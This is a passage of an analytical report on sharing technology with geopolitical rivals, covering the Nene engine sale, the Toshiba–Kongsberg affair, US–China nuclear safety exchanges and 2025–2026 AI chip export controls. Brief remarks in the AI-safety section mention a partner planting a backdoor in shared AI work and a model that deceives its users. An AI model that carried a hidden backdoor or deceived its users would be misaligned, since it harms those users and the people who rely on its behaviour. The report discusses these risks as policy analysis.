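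Under sanctions, a 10% larger technological distance between leader and laggard was associated with about 0.9% fewer patents going from leader to laggard (estimated effect −0.096, standard error 0.018). A 10% increase in the laggard's capacity to absorb technology was associated with about 2.2% more (0.232, standard error 0.045). Both results agree with the model, but they are somewhat fragile. Without capacity in the equation, the effect of distance was only −0.012 and barely significant. The effect of capacity was no longer significant in a comparison of the top and bottom quarters of countries.

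Patents are also a weak measure of technology transfer. A patent publishes an invention while restricting who may use it, and the counts do not separate dual-use inventions from others. Companies tend to patent where they expect to sell, so sanctions may reduce patenting by closing markets, regardless of governments' concerns about arms. The measures of distance and capacity both depend on the laggard's patent total. Most importantly, the test includes no data on arming, the mechanism that makes sharing dangerous in the model. Studies of civilian nuclear assistance come closer to testing this mechanism because they examine whether recipients went on to build weapons.

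Lam and Santacreu find in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* that technology flows between countries are far more sensitive to geopolitical distance than trade in goods is, especially where intellectual property is poorly protected, and that the effect grew after 2017. In their model, companies share less technology because a foreign partner might break a licence. Export controls are worthwhile in the model only if a government values technological leadership as well as consumption.

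### Britain's sale of jet engines

In the spring of 1946, the Soviet Union ordered Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent jet engines from Britain. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow warned that a refusal could damage relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber. The Air Ministry was unworried because Rolls-Royce was confident it would stay several steps ahead of any buyer. But Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin feared that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years.

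The fullest official account of Britain's jet engine sales to the Soviet Union is in Hansard (1953), the record of British parliamentary debates. A. R. W. Low, a junior minister, told the House that the government of the day had withheld an export licence for months before giving way to Soviet pressure. It refused to sell the manufacturing rights, which it classed as secret. The engines were no longer secret, and ministers explained in Hansard (1948) that refusing a licence would have gone against general export policy. Britain supplied 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents before banning further sales in March 1948.

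By July 1948 the Soviets had a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter with a Nene engine. By October 1949 the fighter was in service, and Soviet factories were making a near-exact copy of the engine. The MiG-15 then fought British and American forces in Korea, where it was about 100 miles per hour faster than the American F-80C. Low estimated Britain's lead in this type of engine at five years in 1946 and three or less in 1949.

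Low was attacking the opposition Labour Party, which had been in power in 1946, and its members disputed his account. George Wigg argued that the Soviets had captured German prototypes and might have developed those instead. Low replied that they would not have copied the Nene if they had had anything better. In an earlier exchange (Hansard, 1951), one member cited government experts who had said the Soviets could learn nothing new from the engines. But an examination of captured parts had shown that the MiG-15's engines were copies of the Nene, some with more thrust.

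That evidence proves where the engine came from, but not how long the Soviets would have needed without it. The Spectator (1953) reported that British manufacturers were giving up engines of the Nene type. In May 1954 the Soviets displayed bombers with powerful engines of a newer design. According to Smithsonian magazine, they had produced these engines without British or American examples. The sale seems to have saved them about two years, just before the Korean War.

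It is unclear whether Moscow promised anything in return. Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet That Shocked the West* describes an offer of a production licence in exchange for a promise of non-military use, but Low told Parliament that Britain had refused to sell the manufacturing rights. Either way, Soviet engineers soon put the engines into fighter prototypes. The Soviet Union was only a few years behind and quick to copy, so it was not in the low-technology trap. The sale better fits the variation with purely military technology, in which the leader loses however small the gap.

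### The Toshiba–Kongsberg machines

Britain chose to sell its engines, but in the 1980s two companies helped the Soviet navy by deceiving their own governments. The United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Its rules barred selling the Soviet bloc machine tools that could move along more than two axes at once.

According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine of Japan agreed in April 1981 to supply four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. The machines could shape ship propellers up to 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and harder to find. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computer controls. The export papers described a simpler two-axis machine for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, but the machines were bound for a shipyard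 there. A second order, for four five-axis machines costing $10.7 million, left Japan disguised as drilling equipment.

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988) describes how the scheme came to light. Hitori Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for the trading company that arranged the sale, lost his job and reportedly tried to blackmail Toshiba. When that failed, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Japan later barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more.

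Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Even the lowest is more than 35 times what Toshiba Machine charged for the eight machines, which illustrates how little of the security cost a seller bears. But the machines may have contributed little to the quieter submarines already at sea. According to a December 1987 *Defense News* article, also in the Reagan Library folder, the first of four quieter Soviet classes appeared in 1978, several years before the machines arrived. Two other classes were in the water by 1983, too early to have been launched with the new propellers, though some later boats may have had them.

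Kumagai calculated that the machines could have refitted nearly half the Soviet submarine fleet by then, yet only ten or so boats of the newest classes had become quieter since their launch. He had taken part in the sale, so he was not a neutral witness, but the article found no public evidence against his account. He thought the real danger was that the Soviets could now make propellers much faster. As with the Nene, the sale most likely helped the Soviets by saving them time.

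Wicken attributes the uproar in Washington partly to anger over the trade deficit with Japan and partly to a Pentagon office that was fighting to preserve strict export controls. The affair also showed how hard it is to withhold technology when several countries can supply it. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that a Norwegian inquiry found several Western companies had long been involved in Soviet efforts to obtain military technology. Controls imposed jointly by allies can still have some effect. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* reports that European Union controls have cut exports to Russia by 54% since 2021 and credits them with limiting Russia's access to dual-use technology, though a fall in total exports is only indirect evidence of that.

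### Can a constant gap protect the leader?

Stafford and Trager's bargain keeps the trailing state from ever catching up, which seems to address the concern that it will grow strong enough to demand more. Rolls-Royce made a looser version of this argument in 1946, but Britain was selling a current engine and could not control how fast the Soviets learned from it.

In the arming model, maintaining a constant productivity gap protects the leader only if the gap is measured as a ratio rather than a difference. Suppose again that there is no chance of peace, and that the laggard's productivity starts at 5 while the leader's rises from 100 to 110. If the leader shares just enough to preserve the ratio, the laggard's productivity rises to 5.5 and the leader's payoff rises from 64.2 to 70.6. If it shares enough to preserve the difference of 95, the laggard's productivity triples to 15 and the leader's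 payoff falls to 53.4. If it shares nothing, its payoff rises to 72.0.

Stafford and Trager measure the gap between leader and laggard in units of knowledge, so their bargain keeps the difference constant. A leader worried about arming would therefore have reason to reject the bargain if the laggard were very far behind. If the laggard started at 50, the leader would gain from sharing under either measure.

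### Why the two models disagree

The payoff of 72.0 depends on the assumption that a laggard that receives nothing also learns nothing. In the arming model, the laggard does no research, so it can't cause an accident that harms both countries or promise to stop its research. In the race model, a laggard denied technology resumes its own research, which can cause accidents. Withholding technology looks much less harmful in the arming model because that model leaves out the main drawbacks of doing so.

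Camacho and colleagues also leave out any promise to limit arms, because they assume nobody could enforce it. That assumption accounts for most of the leader's reluctance to share technology. With no transfer and no chance of peace, a laggard with a productivity of 5 seizes goods worth 17.9 from the leader. If both countries could commit to having no arms, each would keep what it produced, and the leader would get 100 instead of 64.2. The laggard would refuse, because it would get only 5 instead of 17.9. But if the leader first raised the laggard's productivity above 17.9, both would gain from disarming. Sharing technology would therefore work even in this model if the two countries could commit to staying disarmed. They can't, because once both had disarmed, either could take everything by building a single weapon.

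The Nene and Toshiba–Kongsberg cases resemble the arming model more than the race model. Soviet work on jet engines and propellers posed little risk of an accident that would harm the West, and nobody tied the sales to an enforceable limit on Soviet weapons. The cases are good evidence about selling military technology to a rival, but provide little evidence about a deal in which the rival gives up dangerous research.

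The race model has the opposite omission, because neither state in it can build weapons. Under the bargain, the laggard saves money on research and is free to spend it on arms. In Stafford and Trager's main example, when the gap is two, the leader's payoff from keeping the deal is only 0.8 higher than from breaking it. The leader would therefore do better to break the deal if those arms reduced its payoff by more than about 0.07 per period until transformative AI arrived.

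## The case for sharing only safety and security technology

A third view is that a leader should share only safety and security technology. The race bargain and the case for withholding both concern technology that makes the trailing state stronger, and a lock that stops a thief from setting off a stolen warhead does not obviously do that. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders in 1962 might have hit an American city, so Washington had a selfish reason to want Soviet missiles locked, even if Moscow promised nothing in return.

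American nuclear laboratories followed this principle in their exchanges with Russia and China in the 1990s. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes these exchanges in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The United States mainly wanted to make the Russian and Chinese nuclear complexes safer and to keep weapons, materials and knowledge from spreading further.

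### How safety help might backfire

Sharing safety technology may reward proliferation. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite American pressure. Giving it advanced safety devices soon afterwards might have led other governments to conclude that states that break the rules get help once they succeed. No government would spend decades building a bomb just to obtain safety devices, but help also confers status, since it treats the recipient as an established nuclear power.

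Help with safety may also encourage riskier deployment. A government that doesn't trust its own controls may store warheads away from their missiles. If it gets good locks, it may mount the warheads on the missiles and spread them among field units. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lock cuts the yearly chance of unauthorised use from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 for each weapon that is ready to fire. The total risk still rises if the government responds by keeping more than four times as many weapons ready. But a state that fears a surprise attack may disperse its weapons even without locks, in which case the locks clearly reduce the risk. The effect therefore depends largely on whether the government kept its weapons in storage because it feared losing control of them, since locks would remove that reason.

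Finally, any official who approves nuclear help for a rival can expect to be accused of giving away secrets, and the charge may be partly true. Supporters answer that a leading state can share the idea of a device without sharing its design. This works better for some devices than for others.

### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code that higher commanders control. The earliest American links, which entered service in the early 1960s, were electromechanical combination locks. Later versions accept several codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They also sit so deep inside the warhead that a thief would have to take the warhead apart to bypass them.

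An environmental sensing device guards against accidents rather than disobedience. It keeps the arming circuit open until it detects the conditions of flight, such as the sustained acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a lorry does not arm because it never undergoes those conditions. To design such a device, an engineer must know the conditions the weapon will meet in flight and how its arming system works. Helping a rival build one therefore means discussing the rival's warhead and probably one's own.

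### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States shared safety and security technology with some rivals but not others. He uses archival records and interviews to reconstruct four decisions, and argues that the complexity of the technology determines how much trust a transfer needs.

Engineers can build their own version of a simple device once they hear the idea. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with those who already have it. To share it, the two sides' engineers have to meet repeatedly and ask detailed questions about each other's weapons, and the leader's engineers may reveal more than they intended.

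The recipient also takes a risk, because it has to let foreigners near its most secret systems and rely on technology it may not fully understand. A foreign lock could contain a hidden weakness, such as one that lets its maker disable the weapon in a crisis. In Ding's theory, rivals share complex devices only where their engineers have worked together long enough to trust each other.

| Recipient | Years | Technology | Trust between engineers | American decision |
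|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Low | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Low | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Low | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | High | Shared |

In the Soviet case, the United States could share the technology just by describing it. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech meant partly for Soviet listeners. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the episode as a precedent for AI and notes that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information.

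American and Russian scientists already knew each other when Washington and Moscow agreed in December 1994 to exchange information on warhead safety and security. The two sides had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, and Hecker had first visited the Russian weapons institutes in 1992. The United States had no comparable history with Pakistan's weapons engineers. American officials worried about what advanced locks would reveal, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

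### The Chinese case from the inside

Hecker's account describes the Chinese case more closely. He took part in the exchanges and argues throughout that they were worthwhile, so he is not neutral, but he reports many details unflattering to his own side.

China made its request earlier than Ding's dates suggest. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and his hosts asked for American help with permissive action links. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

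That was an odd reason. The treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, but China had tested a bomb in 1964 and so met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan does not meet that definition, although it has nuclear weapons, so the legal objection was stronger there. The general idea of a coded lock had been public for twenty years by 1982, so the Chinese presumably wanted something they could not get from a speech, which fits Ding's theory.

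Contacts continued through the 1980s, and in 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. China let them in even though it knew that three of them worked in intelligence. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues sent the Energy Department a white paper on what they had learned. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the explosive goes off by accident at a single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. China relied on careful handling instead.

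Hecker proposed starting with joint scientific research as the best way to build trust, and his Chinese hosts were particularly interested in weapons safety. The State Department restricted the programme to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. The laboratories did get some results, such as a week in Beijing in June 1998 demonstrating how to protect and account for nuclear material. But Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists, and the two sides never got as far as working on weapons safety.

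In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads, and the exchanges stopped. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets through espionage, but thought it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts for safety and non-proliferation.

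Attempts to restart the programme in the following decade failed because the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial".

Cooperation with Chinese civilian institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Hecker could not tell how much of this help reached the military side, because direct contact with it had ended.

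China's weapons scientists also worked with Russian weapons institutes from the early 1990s until at least 2020, mostly on science relevant to weapons rather than on safety. The 1994 white paper suggested that Russia might have helped China with permissive action links. If so, the American refusal did not leave Chinese weapons without these locks. But it deprived the United States of one of its few views into the Chinese programme.

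### Can four cases separate trust from politics?

The Soviet case is Ding's best answer to the objection that Washington simply gives more help to rivals it gets on with. The United States shared its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Yet it withheld later devices from China in the 1990s, when relations with Beijing were far better than they had been with Moscow in the 1960s.

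Decisions about China also varied within the 1990s, when the same American government taught Chinese scientists to account for nuclear material but would not discuss warhead safety with them. Relations with Beijing were the same in both cases, so something about the technology must have mattered. It may have been complexity, since warhead safety is harder to explain than material accounting, or it may have been that warhead safety is much closer to secret weapon designs. None of the four cases separates these two properties.

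The evidence that trust matters is weaker. Russia is the only case of a complex transfer, and it differed from China and Pakistan in other ways. After the Soviet collapse, Washington feared that Russian warheads might go missing. Russia also knew nearly as much about nuclear weapons as the United States, having inherited the experience of 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 for the United States and 45 or 46 for China. Hecker writes that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China would clearly have had more to learn. A leader gives away less when it shares with a near equal, so the size of the gap would also predict that the United States would share with Russia and refuse China and Pakistan.

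Trust also depends partly on politics. Chinese scientists courted Los Alamos for two decades and gave its staff extraordinary access, but the American government kept the relationship from deepening. The weak ties of the late 1990s were therefore as much a result of the decision to withhold as a cause of it. The four cases don't include a better test, such as rivals sharing a complex device although their engineers barely knew each other, or close ties between engineers overcoming their governments' hostility.

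Ding's theory is most useful as a warning about timing. If Ding is right that complex safety technology requires trust between engineers, a leading state cannot wait until a crisis to share it, because the engineers need to have been meeting for years by then.

### Which AI safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues, whose co-authors include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, ask the same question about research on AI safety. They judge each area of research by four risks. Joint work might

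- advance the most capable AI systems everywhere,
- help the rival more than the leader,
- expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor.

They apply these tests to four areas in which governments or researchers already cooperate or have proposed to do so. They consider the first two areas in the table less challenging than the other two, but do not rank the areas further.

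| Area | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it | May require detailed knowledge of each side's chips and data centres |
| Protocols | Agreed procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident | States may bend standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Shared software tools and computing clusters | A rival can use the same machines to build more capable AI |
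| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves | Some tests reveal how to get dangerous performance out of a model |

Verification technology is a good candidate for sharing because knowing how to confirm how much computing power a developer used is of little help in building a better model. A partner could still hide a flaw in the method and later use it to fake compliance, much as Pakistan worried about foreign locks for its nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. This remedy is better than any available for a warhead component, since the recipient can read all of the code.

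Protocols mostly record what all parties already know. Evaluations are harder to share safely, because testers look for ways to get a model's best performance, and those methods are useful outside testing too. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A precise test for a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

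The ranking rests on expert judgement rather than measurement, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of cooperating in each area to later work. This gap matters because the easiest areas may also do the least to make a rival's AI safer. Protocols and verification tools help states agree on rules and check them, but neither repairs a model that deceives its users. Similarly, in the American programme with China, the two sides worked on counting nuclear material and left the warheads unchanged.

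### When a safer model is also a more useful one

The third position assumes that a leader can share safety technology without also sharing capability, which was never entirely true of nuclear weapons. China's last series of tests, which ended in 1996, produced warheads that were smaller and lighter as well as safer, according to research by Hui Zhang that Hecker cites. Safety and capability are often harder to separate in AI.

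Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Developers use this method to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to follow ordinary instructions. When OpenAI applied it to its GPT-3 language model in 2022, people preferred answers from a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original with 175 billion. A laggard given such a method as a safety measure would also get a much better product.

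Safety research can also add to capability indirectly, by making a system fit to use. If AI agents can be monitored reliably, a company will trust them with work it would otherwise have kept from them, and a military may put them in command systems. The worry about deployment that arose with nuclear weapons therefore applies here too, even when a safety method leaves the model unchanged.

Stafford and Trager's race model gives a rough limit on how much capability a safety method can give the laggard before sharing it hurts the leader. In their main example, failures caused by the laggard's research reduce the leader's expected payoff by 0.25 per period. A method that halved the laggard's failure rate would therefore gain the leader 0.125 per period, even if the laggard promised nothing in return. But each extra discovery the laggard has reduces the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period. If the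 method gave the laggard more than about 28% of the benefit of one discovery (0.125 ÷ 0.45), the leader would do better not to share it. The true limit is lower, because the failures stop when the race ends while the laggard keeps what it has learned, and because the extra knowledge improves the laggard's chance of winning.

Some safety work falls well under any such limit, so sharing is not hopeless. A shared definition of an AI incident, for example, adds nothing to a model's abilities. Standards for protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy, are another good candidate. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop these standards jointly while keeping their own security arrangements secret. The standards would make it harder for criminals to steal a powerful model from the laggard, though they would also hinder the leader's spies. They would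 not protect open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

### What American and Chinese researchers exchange

Much safety knowledge passes between the United States and China without either government deciding to share it. Researchers in the two countries collaborate on AI more than those in any other pair of countries. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues find that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. However, their complete data end in 2022, and most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

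In more recent exchanges, researchers from both countries contributed to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, which lists problems that competitors have a common interest in solving. Two months later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as American companies' safety policies had already done. Like the first nuclear locks, such thresholds are an idea that a rival can adopt after reading about it. Neither document is evidence that engineers from the two countries have taught each other the practical skills that, in Ding's theory, complex safety technology requires.

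Contact between governments has been more limited. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that official engagement on AI safety had been halted for two years before Washington and Beijing said they would resume it. In September 2026 they agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* describes an American idea that comes closer to sharing technology. It would ask AI laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information.

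Laboratories may be reluctant to test each other's models even when they are in the same country. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*. Bucknall and colleagues count evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation because joint testing can require privileged access to a partner's models and systems.

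The two governments also disagree about what the talks are for. Former American officials interviewed in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) value the talks partly for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Thorbecke quotes a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Each side's view of the talks gives the other a reason to share less. The Chinese weapons scientists of 1990 let intelligence analysts see their test site because they wanted to learn how American laboratories worked. Chinese AI developers are much closer to the American frontier than those scientists were, so they would learn less from such a visit while having more to protect.

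## The case for selling products while keeping the know-how

A leader can also sell its rival finished products, which in AI usually means chips or access to a model. The seller earns revenue, the buyer has less reason to develop a substitute, and the seller can stop supplying if relations worsen. Unlike Stafford and Trager's bargain, this arrangement needs no promise from the buyer. American dealings with China over AI chips show how hard the arrangement is to sustain in practice.

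### Who wants to sell, and why

Howard Lutnick, the American Commerce Secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should keep its best chips at home but sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, wrote in a statement to the Senate Banking Committee that America is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers (Huang, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, referred to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" while announcing a new restriction (BIS, 2026).

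The addiction Lutnick had in mind comes largely from software. Most AI developers write code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own programming tools. A laboratory that switches to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, has to rewrite and retune much of its code. Few companies will do this while they can buy Nvidia's chips, so Huawei gets fewer customers and less money to improve its products.

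A government may see the choice differently from a company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would get 100 units of computing a year from imported chips and 60 from domestic ones. If it relies on imports and the supplier cuts it off, its older machines still provide 10. If the probability of a cutoff is q, imports provide 100 − 90q units on average, which is more than 60 only if q is below 44%. Once domestic chips improve to 80, that threshold falls to 22%. A supplier that keeps threatening to stop sales raises the buyer's estimate of q and so reduces its own leverage. The buyer can also hedge by importing chips while subsidising its own, as China has done.

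### From the 2022 controls to the H200

In October 2022, the United States stopped sales to China of chips that both calculated and exchanged data above set speeds. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly but calculated almost as fast. A second rule, in October 2023, blocked those versions by limiting calculation itself. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had 15% of the TPP of its leading chip but faster memory, so it still ran trained models well.

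| Chip | Maker | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | Nvidia | 36,000 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 12,000 | 3.2 |

American policy changed direction twice in 2025. In April the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then the obstacle was Beijing, whose regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting.

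On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has six to seven times the total processing performance of the H20. A rule published in January 2026 set conditions that included testing the chips in the United States and capping sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

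Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing had also been holding back imports. In August it began to allow them case by case, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips.

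James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Chinese sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion total revenue for the quarter, so losing them would have had little effect on the company, though before the controls China had provided perhaps a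 fifth or more of its data-centre revenue.

### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese companies have also rented computing power from data centres in other countries. A leading state that wants leverage should prefer renting to selling, because a data centre's operator can end a rental at once, whereas a chip sold to China keeps working for years. But Washington gets that leverage only if it can give orders to the operator, and many of the data centres serving Chinese customers belong to companies in South-East Asia.

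A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to provide this control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. The limit also covers groups of linked data centres. Operators already above it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned buyers.

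Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on Nvidia chips about as fast as an H200. A cluster of 760 H200s could repeat that training in about five months. The limit leaves enough computing power for research and for serving customers, but very little for training a 2026 frontier model.

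BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen this happen before. It may be a sign that officials who favoured sales had lost influence within the administration.

### What Congress would allow

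Congress has been moving the same way. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export control measures and was on track to pass within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling and, as first introduced, would have required exported chips to carry a means of confirming their location. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act.

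Smuggling helped to change lawmakers' minds. Huang conceded at the Senate hearing that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Smuggled chips give the leading state little leverage, because it doesn't know who has them and cannot make their supply depend on good behaviour.

The bill would still allow case-by-case sales of the H200 to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, and Nvidia has already begun shipping Blackwell's successor. China could thus buy outdated products from the leader, somewhat as the laggard in Stafford and Trager's bargain receives outdated discoveries, but China would not have to give up any research.

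Opponents of the chip controls in the defence bill want to keep the American chip industry free to compete. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to leave the controls out for that reason. Beijing also objected when the controls were first added to the bill in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

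### The case against selling

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of boosting the company's profits at the expense of national security. She said she had never met an American who wants China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The economic argument behind this is that China has talented researchers, plentiful electricity and capable companies, so a leading state that sells it chips supplies what it most lacks.

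Estimates of Chinese chip output support this case. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire compared total computing power instead of the number of chips. He projected that Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and expanding production faster.

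Even modest sales may have added a great deal to China's supply of computing power. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales in one quarter made up only 2% of its revenue. If it charged about $30,000 for each chip, it sold roughly 80,000, which together would have about 70% of the computing power of the 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in an average quarter of 2026.

Chinese developers have repeatedly named chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to training with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote far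 more to research. After the November rule, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips.

The Chinese laboratories' statements about a chip shortage are consistent with the production figures. Laboratories that want to import chips have an interest in stressing the shortage, which also gives them an excuse for falling behind. But they were reporting it before Washington offered the H200, and DeepSeek's remark about V3.2 appeared in a technical paper, where it explained a weakness in the company's own product. The shortage slows Chinese laboratories, but they have still stayed within months of their American rivals.

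Another objection is that the leader gets no restraint in return. The American conditions bind the companies that buy chips, while Beijing promises nothing about its AI research or its weapons. In the main example of Stafford and Trager's model, an additional discovery by the laggard reduces the leader's payoff by about 9 points over time. If imported chips raised the laggard's chance of a discovery from 40% to 50% per period, each period of sales would reduce the leader's payoff by about 0.9 points, almost as much as it spends on its own research. The leader would have to earn more than that from the chips to benefit overall. It would also become more likely to lose the race.

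### Does selling create dependence?

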